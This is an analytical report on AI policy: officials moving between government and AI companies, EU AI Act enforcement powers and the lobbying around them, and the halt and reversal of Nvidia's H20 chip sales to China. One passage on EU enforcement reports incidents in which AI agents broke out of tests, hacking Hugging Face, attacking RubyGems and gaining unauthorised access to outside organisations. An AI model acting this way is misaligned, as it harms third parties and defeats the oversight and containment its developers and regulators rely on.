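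Sriram Krishnan, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, moved to the White House as senior policy adviser on AI and helped shape Trump's AI Action Plan. *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he would leave at the end of June 2026 to start an outside institution for AI policy. An adviser with such a plan has a reason to stay on good terms with possible donors. If they included AI investors, recommending a halt to AI development could cost him funding for the new institution.

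Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was probably the person from the technology industry who came closest to a decision of this kind, and his background did not make him reluctant to confront an AI company. He was once second-in-command at the ride-hailing company Uber, and he led the Defense Department's negotiations with Anthropic, according to The Verge's *Pete Hegseth’s Pentagon AI bro squad includes a former Uber executive*.

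The people coordinating White House AI policy later in 2026 had weaker ties to the industry. Susie Wiles, then Trump's chief of staff, managed it for eight months, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*. In October, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, took over. He also leads a task force that had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026). Clayton has spent most of his career as a lawyer, so he has less to gain from the industry's success than Sacks did but depends more on others to judge whether a model is dangerous.

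### From government to the companies

Several people who wrote or ran AI policy under President Biden now work for or advise Anthropic. Other companies have also hired former officials, some of them years after they left government.

| Person | Main government post | Company role |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director of the US AI Safety Institute, until February 2025 | Anthropic: head of Beneficial Deployments, from 2025 |
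| Tarun Chhabra | Technology coordinator at the National Security Council, until January 2025 | Anthropic: head of national security policy, from 2025 |
| Ben Buchanan | White House special adviser on AI, until January 2025 | Anthropic: outside adviser |
| Rishi Sunak | UK prime minister, until July 2024 | Anthropic and Microsoft: part-time senior adviser, from October 2025 |
| George Osborne | UK chancellor of the exchequer, until July 2016 | OpenAI: head of OpenAI for Countries; hired in December 2025 |
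| Ann O'Leary | Chief of staff to Governor Newsom, until about the end of 2020 | OpenAI: vice president of global policy, from January 2026 |
| Chris Liddell | White House deputy chief of staff, until January 2021 | Anthropic: board member, from February 2026 |

Kelly's institute, which later became CAISI, signed agreements in August 2024 to test new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Because the Anthropic agreement involved specific parties, she can presumably never represent Anthropic before the government on it. She may still tell her colleagues how government testers work. Her job at Anthropic is to promote the use of Claude in fields such as health and education, which doesn't require her to lobby her old department.

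Chhabra worked on limits to chip exports to China. Those limits were mostly general rules, which the lifetime ban does not cover, so Anthropic could use his knowledge of export law when the Commerce Department sent it an export-control letter in June 2026. Buchanan returned to Johns Hopkins University after leaving the White House and is an outside adviser to Anthropic.

As prime minister, Rishi Sunak founded Britain's AI Safety Institute and hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in 2023. He was still a member of Parliament when he took posts at Anthropic and Microsoft. The committee that advised former ministers on new jobs warned that people might think he was giving the companies unfair access to government. It told him not to lobby ministers or officials for two years after he left office, a period that ended in July 2026, and not to advise on bids for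 UK government contracts. He said he would avoid UK policy and give his pay to charity. The committee could only advise, so these limits depended mostly on his concern for his reputation.

Osborne's post at OpenAI could more directly affect how politically difficult it would be for a government to order a halt. OpenAI for Countries helps governments build data centres and introduce the company's products. If a country's schools and tax office relied on ChatGPT, a minister who ordered OpenAI to stop would disrupt the government's own work. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, made a comparable move when he became an adviser to the AI company Mistral.

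O'Leary and Liddell joined AI companies several years after leaving government. O'Leary had spent more than four years at the law firm Jenner & Block, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Recruits Ex-Newsom, Clinton Adviser for Global Policy Job* (2026). She left Newsom's office long before SB 1047, so her work for him is not evidence about the veto, but she knows the governor of the state where OpenAI is based. Anthropic appointed Liddell during its dispute with the Defense Department. The company cited his experience in governance and technology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* (2026). His links to Trump's first administration did not prevent the two federal actions that followed.

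Hiring former officials can also make enemies. Anthropic annoyed Trump officials working on AI by recruiting Biden staff, according to O'Regan's *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach*. By June 2025 the company was close to hiring a Republican as its top government relations official. Personal relations were still bad a year later and contributed to the order that took Anthropic's models offline, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Anthropic's ties to the Biden administration probably made it politically safer for the Trump administration to act against the company.

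### How many Biden officials went to the industry

The most systematic count, the Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), covers only people who worked in the executive branch under Biden. As of 3 August, it included 98 former senior officials who were employees or board members of AI companies. The researchers judged seniority by title and scope of work, and checked each career against professional biographies and government records.

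The Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) counted over 100 former Biden officials hired by the industry. OpenAI had hired 22, Anthropic 14, Meta 9 and Palantir 3. OpenAI's recruits included Katrina Mulligan and Sasha Baker, who had both worked at the Defense Department, and two people from the office that subsidised chip factories. The total also includes hires by chipmakers, venture capital firms, start-ups, trade groups and consultancies with AI clients.

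The count shows where people went, but not whether AI companies hire an unusual number of officials, because the group did not report how many senior Biden officials there were or how many joined banks, law firms or universities. Most political appointees had to leave when the administration changed in January 2025, and the group acknowledged that Trump's cuts might have pushed out others who had planned to stay. A search of public biographies will miss some consultants, but the total also includes people whose jobs have little to do with lobbying, such as a former State Department official who manages a child safety project at Meta.

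The Revolving Door Project wants a future Democratic administration to keep these people out of senior posts, especially in AI policy and procurement, so it had a reason to define the industry broadly. Its work on the Trump administration consists of critical profiles of individuals, which cannot be compared with the total for the Biden administration. These sources therefore don't show that either party's officials are closer to the industry than the other's.

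An official deciding whether to order a halt at an AI company may think about future jobs in the industry long before she leaves government. If she orders OpenAI to halt, she may lose the chance to work there, although a rival might still hire her. A well-founded order could also improve her prospects at a company that values safety expertise. Most research on whether the hope of a later job softens enforcement covers other industries.

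### Researchers who test models for governments

Government bodies that test frontier models need people who understand how companies build them, and many of those people have worked at the companies. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, came from OpenAI and became the prime minister's AI adviser in 2025. In the United States, Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Before taking the job, he gave up his seat on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board.

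These researchers may supply the evidence for a halt order and later judge whether a company has fixed the problem. They do not sign the orders themselves, and the UK government set up its institute without legal power to block a release. A researcher who still owns shares in a developer could gain or lose a lot of money depending on her judgement. In the United States, section 208 would cover the shares, but not her hope of returning to the company or her trust in former colleagues, either of which could make her too lenient. She might also be unusually hard on an employer she left after a quarrel.

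The best argument for hiring people from AI companies is that outsiders can easily misread a test. Suppose a developer announces that its model no longer helps people attack power grids. The model may refuse every question on the government's old list but still answer the same questions if a user splits them into harmless-looking steps. Someone who has trained models to refuse such requests would know to check for this. A less experienced tester might let the model back online too early, or keep it offline because they misunderstood a harmless failure. Governments can also hire academics or people from independent testing groups, but few of them have seen how a company trains its largest models.

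In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI, but he lasted four days, according to Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year*. The Washington Post reported that the department asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk. A department official said only that the department had decided to go in another direction while Burns was still completing the paperwork, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. That statement does not contradict the Post's account.

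Burns could have kept the job and avoided a conflict of interest by staying out of decisions about Anthropic for a year while someone else supervised the tests of its models. This would have been awkward, because Anthropic is one of the few companies whose models CAISI most needs to test. But if his past employment was the only objection, the White House also gave up his expertise on every other developer. The episode also showed other researchers that they could leave a well-paid job for a government post and lose that post within a week because of where they used to work.

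Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, replaced Burns but resigned in July after three months (Axios, *Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026). Arvind Raman, who heads the standards agency that houses CAISI, became acting director (Mitchell, *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns*, 2026). After so many leadership changes, CAISI would probably find it harder to defend a test result that a company or the White House disliked.

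### Executives who hold both roles

Some people advise the government while keeping their company jobs. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that when Sacks became co-chair of the science council with Kratsios, its members included Zuckerberg, the investor Marc Andreessen and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. All three stayed at their companies. The council can only advise, but Zuckerberg lobbied against the May order within two months of his appointment, which shows how useful access to the president can be. He might well have reached Trump without a seat on the council.

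In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. They were Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer; and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI who was advising the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab. Their unit, Detachment 201, advises the Army on using technology, and each was to serve about 120 hours a year.

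Critics objected that the men would advise a customer of their companies. The Army said it would keep them off projects that could benefit them or their employers financially. Three days after the ceremony, the Defense Department announced a contract with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. A contract of that size normally takes months to prepare, so Weil's commission probably did not cause it.

The four officers cannot exclude a supplier from defence systems, but they might influence such a decision informally, because generals who work with them may ask what they think of a product. An executive from OpenAI would lose money if the Pentagon dropped OpenAI, but might gain if it dropped Anthropic. There is no public evidence that any of the four took part in the 2026 dispute with Anthropic. The Army has a reasonable argument for the scheme, since few senior technologists would give up their careers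 to become full-time officers.

### Fellowships paid for by AI safety donors

People worried about catastrophic risks from AI have also paid to put staff in government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, trains people in technology policy and pays many of them to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Its main early funder was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which gives away money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Politico reported in October 2023 that Horizon was paying more than a dozen AI fellows, some in offices working on AI legislation.

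Critics told Politico that the fellows were drawing attention to distant catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also suspected that the funders' preferred rules, such as licences for the most advanced models, would protect leading developers from competition. The funders had close ties to two of those developers. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, an Open Philanthropy co-founder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025.

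These ties are a fair reason for scrutiny, but they do not all create the same incentives. A licensing law might help Anthropic against smaller rivals, while a halt order against Anthropic would reduce the value of Moskovitz's investment. Horizon describes itself as nonpartisan, and its fellows in Congress take direction from the member or committee that hosts them. Congress has few staff with technical training, and members who want such staff often cannot afford them. Still, a donor who chooses which kind of expert to fund can influence which risks a member hears about first. Fellows may also hope to work later for nonprofits with the same donors, which could make them reluctant to question the case for stricter rules.

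AI companies have used the same method. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for AI fellows in the Senate, through a programme run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The association, not the companies, selected the fellows, just as Horizon selects its own. The objection that donors may influence legislation applies to both arrangements.

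Fellows may help write laws that allow halt orders, though they cannot issue the orders themselves. Junior staff often draft changes as small as the one that made lawsuits optional under SB 1047. Donors generally do not have to report fellowship funding as lobbying, because paying a salary is not a lobbying contact. The public therefore has to rely on the programmes and host offices to disclose who pays.

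## Lobbying over the European Union's AI Act

European Union (EU) regulators can take a specific company's AI model off the market because of the danger it poses, a power that California and New York came close to creating. The power comes from Article 93 of the AI Act, a 2024 law that technology companies and several governments had lobbied to weaken. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. By early December the Commission had sent companies questions but had not announced a restriction on any model.

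### From a request for documents to a recall

Article 93 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. The official texts, the European Commission's *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*, give the Commission four powers:

| Article | What the Commission may do | Condition | Use by early December 2026 |
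|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | It needs them to check whether the provider is complying | Requests to more than 30 companies since 24 August |
| 92 | Test the model, with access that can include source code | The information is insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk | None announced |
| 93 | Require the provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | None announced |
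| 101 | Fine the provider | The provider broke the rules or ignored a request, intentionally or negligently | None announced |

The Commission may not have to take these steps in order. Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission demands measures to reduce a systemic risk, but not before it orders a withdrawal or recall. In an emergency, the Commission could arguably order a withdrawal immediately, though a court might ask why it had not evaluated the model first.

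The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, may open a "structured dialogue" with the company before it acts. If the company offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies often settle by promising to change their behaviour. The option makes a full withdrawal less likely, because officials can get a legally binding result without taking the product off the market.

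Under Article 93, the Commission makes "requests", but it can fine a provider that ignores one up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, so the largest fine it could have faced in 2026 was about $400 million. A fast-growing company could afford that, but open defiance would alarm its European customers. A withdrawal would apply only to the EU market, so the company could keep training the model and selling it elsewhere.

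### The first questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission also asked how much access developers give outside testers and how they monitor models after release, but most of the requests concerned copyright.

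The more serious inquiry followed several incidents in which AI agents broke out of tests. An OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. They had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

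Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said publicly on 11 September that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considered it new for the Commission to mention a recall in connection with specific incidents. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the Commission also confirmed that OpenAI had not formally reported another incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the software library RubyGems. The law requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay, but it does not say exactly how serious an incident has to be.

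It is unclear whether Article 93 covers models that are still in testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but the Commission argues that developers' safety duties begin with a model's main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) that experts do not agree, because the Act is a product law built around the moment of sale. Even if the Commission is right about the duties, it cannot withdraw a model that was never on sale, though it might still require better containment. A company could also avoid a withdrawal by announcing that it had already shut the model down and was using another.

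The AI Office is also short of staff. The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people when the new powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 by 2030.

### Keeping general-purpose models out of the high-risk category

The Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated AI by its use. Software for hiring staff or marking exams counted as "high-risk" and carried strict duties, but the proposal contained almost nothing about models with many uses. In 2022 member states discussed applying the high-risk rules to general-purpose systems as well. Google and Microsoft argued that the duties should fall on whoever used a model for a risky purpose.

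OpenAI made a similar argument in a paper it gave to EU officials in September 2022, which TIME published the following June. OpenAI wrote that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", although customers might use the model in high-risk ways. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he took this back within days.

OpenAI largely got what it wanted on this point. The version the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk, but put them in a separate category with fewer duties. OpenAI told TIME that it supported the change. A good argument for the change was that many of the high-risk rules make little sense for a model whose developer cannot list its uses in advance.

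The change also affected who could order a halt. National authorities in the 27 member states can withdraw dangerous high-risk systems, while the Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Christoph saw an advantage in centralized enforcement, because some national regulators have been slow to enforce the EU's privacy law. But it also means a company has to persuade only one institution not to act, and no national regulator can use Article 93 if the Commission hesitates.

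### Mistral, Paris and Berlin

The separate category faced opposition in the autumn of 2023, mainly from European companies and governments. Mistral, a Paris start-up founded that spring, argued that Europe should regulate the uses of AI rather than the underlying models. Its adviser Cédric O, who had left the French government in May 2022, owned shares in the company. In June 2023 he had helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 executives warned that the Parliament's text would harm Europe's competitiveness. He and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, sat on a committee that advised the French government on generative AI.

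Cédric O had a large financial interest in the result. The French magazine Capital reported that he paid about €176 for shares worth roughly €23 million after Mistral raised money that December. Yet the French government might have sided with Mistral without him, because President Emmanuel Macron wanted a French competitor to the American developers. Germany had a similar interest in its own start-up, Aleph Alpha.

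In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for the most capable models, without penalties at first. The Parliament's negotiators refused to drop binding rules. On 8 December the two sides agreed that all general-purpose developers would have to document their models, respect copyright and summarise their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" would also have to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report incidents. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold.

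Mistral lost on the main question but won useful concessions. The Act exempts open models below the threshold from most of the documentation duties, and Mistral's models at the time were well below it. Lobbying came closest to removing the EU's power over frontier models in this dispute, because if the three governments had prevailed, the Commission would probably have had no binding duties to enforce through Article 93, at least at first.

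In February 2024, before the Parliament's final vote, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft and an investment of about €15 million from the company. Some members of the Parliament complained that Mistral had presented itself as Europe's independent alternative while negotiating with an American company. The partnership is a fair reason to doubt Mistral's claim to independence, but it does not show that Microsoft directed Mistral's lobbying.

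### The code of practice and the digital omnibus

The Act describes developers' duties in general terms, so the Commission asked 13 independent experts to write a code of practice explaining how to meet them. Nearly 1,000 companies, researchers and civil society groups took part. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that model developers got their own workshops with the experts, while most other participants had to rely on written comments and short questions.

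Google objected in early 2025 to compulsory external testing, and the US government wrote to the Commission that April to oppose the draft code. The final code, published in July, kept external testing for models with systemic risk but allowed exceptions when a model was similar to one already shown to be safe or when the developer could not find a qualified tester. These exceptions could leave the Commission with less independent evidence when it seeks to have a model withdrawn from the market. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

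More than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the same month for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that would delay the high-risk rules until technical standards were ready.

Negotiators agreed on the AI amendments on 7 May 2026, and the member states gave final approval on 29 June (Shumaker, *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI*). The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into other products (European Outdoor Group, *Council final green light on AI Omnibus*).

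Companies won a delay of 12 to 16 months for high-risk systems but none for general-purpose models. The omnibus left Article 93 unchanged. According to the law firm Freshfields, it also kept a duty to register some systems that the Commission had wanted to exempt, but reduced the paperwork. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the omnibus gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role. That could make a halt harder in practice if the extra cases take officials away from testing frontier models.

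The lack of standards was a real problem because companies could not easily prove compliance without them. The high-risk rules also affect banks, hospitals and manufacturers across Europe, so the campaign for delay had far more allies than the frontier developers had. Those developers had a weaker case for a delay because their duties for general-purpose models had already applied since August 2025 and most large developers had promised to follow the code.

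### What the EU's lobbying register counts

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl calculated in October 2025 that 733 technology companies and trade associations were spending €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, up from €113 million two years earlier. Meta spent the most, about €10 million, less than half of what it spent on US federal lobbying in 2025.

The researchers added up declarations in the EU's transparency register. Companies report their own estimates there once a year, usually as a range, and do not divide the money by subject. The €151 million therefore covers privacy, competition and online content as well as AI, and like some of the US totals it may count trade-association fees twice. The total grew from 2023 partly because it includes more organisations than the 651 covered earlier.

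Records of meetings are more specific. Corporate Europe Observatory found that 84 of the 97 meetings senior Commission officials held on AI in 2023 were with companies or trade associations. But neither this count nor the €151 million includes lobbying by governments, which do not have to register. Both figures therefore omit France's resistance in 2023 and Washington's letter against the code, which may have mattered more than any company's budget.

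### Using Article 93 against an American company

Most developers of frontier models available in Europe are American, and the US government has repeatedly threatened to retaliate against EU technology rules. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. That November his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked lower steel tariffs to changes in the EU's digital rules. If the Commission ordered a model withdrawn from the EU market, it would also have to deal with the US response, because it negotiates trade for the whole EU.

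The Commission's record with other technology laws suggests that such threats can delay a decision without preventing it. In September 2025 it postponed a €2.95 billion competition fine against Google after its trade commissioner objected, but imposed the fine a few days later. In December it fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, two years after opening the case. The US government then barred a former commissioner, Thierry Breton, and four other Europeans from entering the country. It also threatened restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral among the possible targets. Using Article 93 against an American developer could therefore harm Mistral, the European company that had lobbied hardest against the rules the article enforces.

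A fine is also much easier to defend than the withdrawal of an AI model. X stayed online after its fine, but a withdrawal could disrupt thousands of European businesses that have built products on the model, and many of them would blame the Commission even if Washington did nothing. A two-year inquiry would be far too slow for a dangerous model, which its developer might have replaced several times by then.

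The agent incidents and Washington's own order against Anthropic in June 2026 have made a withdrawal politically easier. The incidents gave the Commission concrete harms to cite, and the order makes it harder for US officials to argue that governments should never take a model offline. Trump still controls trade policy, but the Financial Times, as summarised by Uuk, reported that EU leaders hoped the Democratic victory in November would make Washington more willing to discuss global AI rules.

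Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office needs "political backing, resources, and technical expertise to act immediately". In November a group of civil society organisations, researchers and two members of the Parliament asked EU leaders to support the full range of measures, including removal from the market. There is no public evidence that a trade threat has stopped the Commission from using Article 93. The Commission may be cautious after four months just because a small office is still collecting facts. If the Commission acts, it will probably begin with binding commitments or a limit on one risky function, since either would be easier to defend in Washington and to European customers than full removal from the market.

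## Nvidia and the 2025 halt on chip sales to China

In April 2025 the US government halted sales of the H20 chip to China by telling Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, that it now needed a licence to sell the chip there. Three months later the government promised to grant the licences, and by the end of the year President Trump had agreed to let Nvidia sell China a much more powerful chip.

### The licence requirement

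The United States has barred Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China since 2022, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with those limits, making it much slower at calculation but keeping the fast memory that is especially useful for running a trained model.

The government told Nvidia about the new requirement in an "is-informed" letter on 9 April 2025, and on 14 April it said the requirement would last indefinitely. It cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, according to a securities filing by Nvidia (2025). The requirement covered any company with its headquarters or parent company in China. It also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, the speeds at which a chip exchanges data with its memory and with other chips.

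Nvidia could still apply for licences, but it was unclear whether the government would grant any. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025) described the order as a ban.

Nvidia first warned investors of up to $5.5 billion in charges for unsold stock and purchase commitments. The actual charge was $4.5 billion, according to the quarterly results it published in May (Nvidia, 2025). The company had sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips that quarter before the order stopped it from shipping another $2.5 billion. Its total revenue still rose 69 per cent from a year earlier, to $44.1 billion.

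### The reversal

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump shortly before each of the main decisions.

| Huang's meeting with Trump | Decision that followed |
|---|---|
| Early April 2025, dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club | 9 April: H20 sales to China need a licence |
| 10 July 2025, White House | 14 July: Nvidia announces that the government has promised licences |
| 6 August 2025, White House | 8 August: the Commerce Department starts to issue licences |
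| 3 December 2025, Washington | 8 December: Trump says he will allow sales of the H200 |

In July the government kept the licence requirement and changed only how it would answer applications, which it could do without publishing any evidence that the risk had fallen. Trump called the H20 "obsolete", but old chips can still be useful in a supercomputer if a buyer has enough of them.

On 11 August Trump confirmed that Nvidia would give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales to China. He said he had asked for 20 per cent and Huang had negotiated him down. Nvidia's smaller rival AMD accepted the same terms for a similar chip. The agreement was legally doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for export licence applications. At the end of August Nvidia told investors that the government had still not published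 a rule to put the agreement into effect.

The government probably collected little or nothing from the deal, because Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20 chips between August and October.

In December Trump approved sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's raw computing speed, and of AMD's MI325X. Lawfare called the reversals a departure from the long-standing US position that national security export controls are not negotiable. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption against such sales with case-by-case review. The government's share also rose to 25 per cent, which it would collect as a tariff when the chips passed through the United States on their way to China (Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after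 Huang's exit* (2026)). Collecting it as an import tariff was probably meant to avoid the ban on export taxes.

### The case for keeping the halt

Supporters of the halt argued that Chinese buyers were already using the H20 in ways US rules prohibited. A policy group quoted in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* wrote that the Chinese internet company Tencent had installed H20s in a facility used to train a large model. The group thought this "very likely" broke the limits on chips for supercomputers, and it suspected the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek of a similar breach. If the group was right, the government's stated reason for the halt was sound, and promising licences three months later did not address that concern.

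In July 2025, 20 security specialists and former officials, including Trump's former deputy national security adviser Matt Pottinger, asked the government to restore the halt. They argued that the H20's fast memory made it a powerful chip for running advanced models, even though it was too slow to be the best choice for training them. Chinese companies and the Chinese military could therefore benefit from it even if they trained their models on other hardware.

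Others worried about supply, because Nvidia cannot make as many advanced chips as its customers want. A chip made for China may use factory capacity or memory that could have gone into one for an American company. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published a statement in which FDD Action, a group that favours tighter controls, said that American chips must not support Chinese military and intelligence systems, "especially at the expense of American innovators".

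Huang replied that export controls would encourage China to develop its own chips and shut American companies out of the market. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Say no to veto* added that Nvidia would lose money it needed for research, while China's overall progress in AI would hardly slow. This is a serious objection to a permanent ban, but a weaker one to a halt of a year or two, since building a competitive chip industry takes much longer. A short delay could still be valuable if AI is advancing quickly.

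### The GAIN AI Act

While the administration was easing the halt, some members of Congress tried to restrict chip sales by law. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, led the GAIN AI Act in the Senate. It would have made chipmakers offer their advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The bill was not an outright ban on sales to China, but it would have had much the same effect if American companies had wanted every chip Nvidia could make.

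The Senate included the measure in the annual defence bill it passed in October 2025. The House had passed its version in September without the measure, according to Akin Gump's *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions* (2025), so negotiators from the two chambers had to decide whether to keep it.

Microsoft supported the bill, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* reported that Amazon also supported it. Microsoft and Amazon are large customers of Nvidia and would have gained priority over Chinese buyers. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also backed the bill. Its president, Brad Carson, who later helped lead Public First Action, called it "a major win" for competitiveness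 and national security in Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025).

Nvidia said there was no evidence that American buyers were having trouble getting chips on time. Tom's Hardware considered this technically true, because China could buy only slower versions that American customers did not need. That defence became much weaker when Trump approved sales to China of the H200, which American companies also use.

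David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, helped Nvidia by urging Senate Republicans to drop the measure. The administration feared that it would interfere with plans to sell American chips around the world and with its recent deals on sales to China, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The July reversal had therefore given the White House a reason to oppose any law that might restore the halt.

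In early December the negotiators left the measure out. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) called this a "massive lobbying win". Congressional leaders may simply have wanted to avoid disputes over AI, since they also kept the ban on state AI laws out of the bill. But they did include another contentious measure on China, limits on American investment in Chinese technology, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *ICYMI* (2025). The White House's opposition probably mattered more than Nvidia's lobbyists, although Nvidia may have helped bring about that opposition.

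### Lobbying and the other explanations

The best evidence for Huang's influence is that three decisions in Nvidia's favour came within five days of his meetings with Trump. But the April halt also came within days of a meeting. NPR reported on 9 April that the White House had dropped its plan to restrict the H20 after Huang attended the Mar-a-Lago dinner, where guests paid $1 million each. The government told Nvidia about the licence requirement the same day. Huang also joined Trump on a trip to the Gulf in May, two months before the halt eased. The two met so often that a meeting shortly before a decision may be a coincidence. Officials may also have arranged meetings because a decision was near.

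Ordinary lobbying explains less. Nvidia's reported spending was low in the months before the July reversal, and only rose sharply afterwards.

Trade talks are a better explanation for the July decision. In April 2025 China had restricted exports of several rare earths and the magnets made from them, and carmakers outside China were soon running short. The two governments agreed in June to ease some of their restrictions. On 15 July Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the H20 had been part of the deal over magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it a negotiating chip. Both men had a reason to present the reversal as a good bargain, so their statements are not conclusive. Rare earths are a weaker explanation for the H200 decision, because Trump and President Xi Jinping had already agreed on a truce in October. Trump may have wanted to protect that truce, but China made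 no obvious new concession in return for the H200.

Some officials also believed that selling chips would keep China dependent on American technology. Lutnick said the aim was to sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to it. Huang had made the same argument in milder terms for years, so it is hard to separate his influence from the administration's own views. China's response counts against the argument, since the Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remark offended Chinese leaders and helped persuade regulators to discourage purchases. Supporters of sales could reply that the halt had already shown Beijing that American supplies were unreliable.

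Revenue may explain why the Commerce Department issued no licences until August, but it cannot explain the July promise, which came four weeks before the 15 per cent agreement. If H20 sales had returned to $4.6 billion a quarter, the government would have received about $690 million a quarter, a small sum compared with the roughly $5 trillion it collects each year. The payments may have had more political than financial value, because Trump could tell critics that the public was getting something for the chips.

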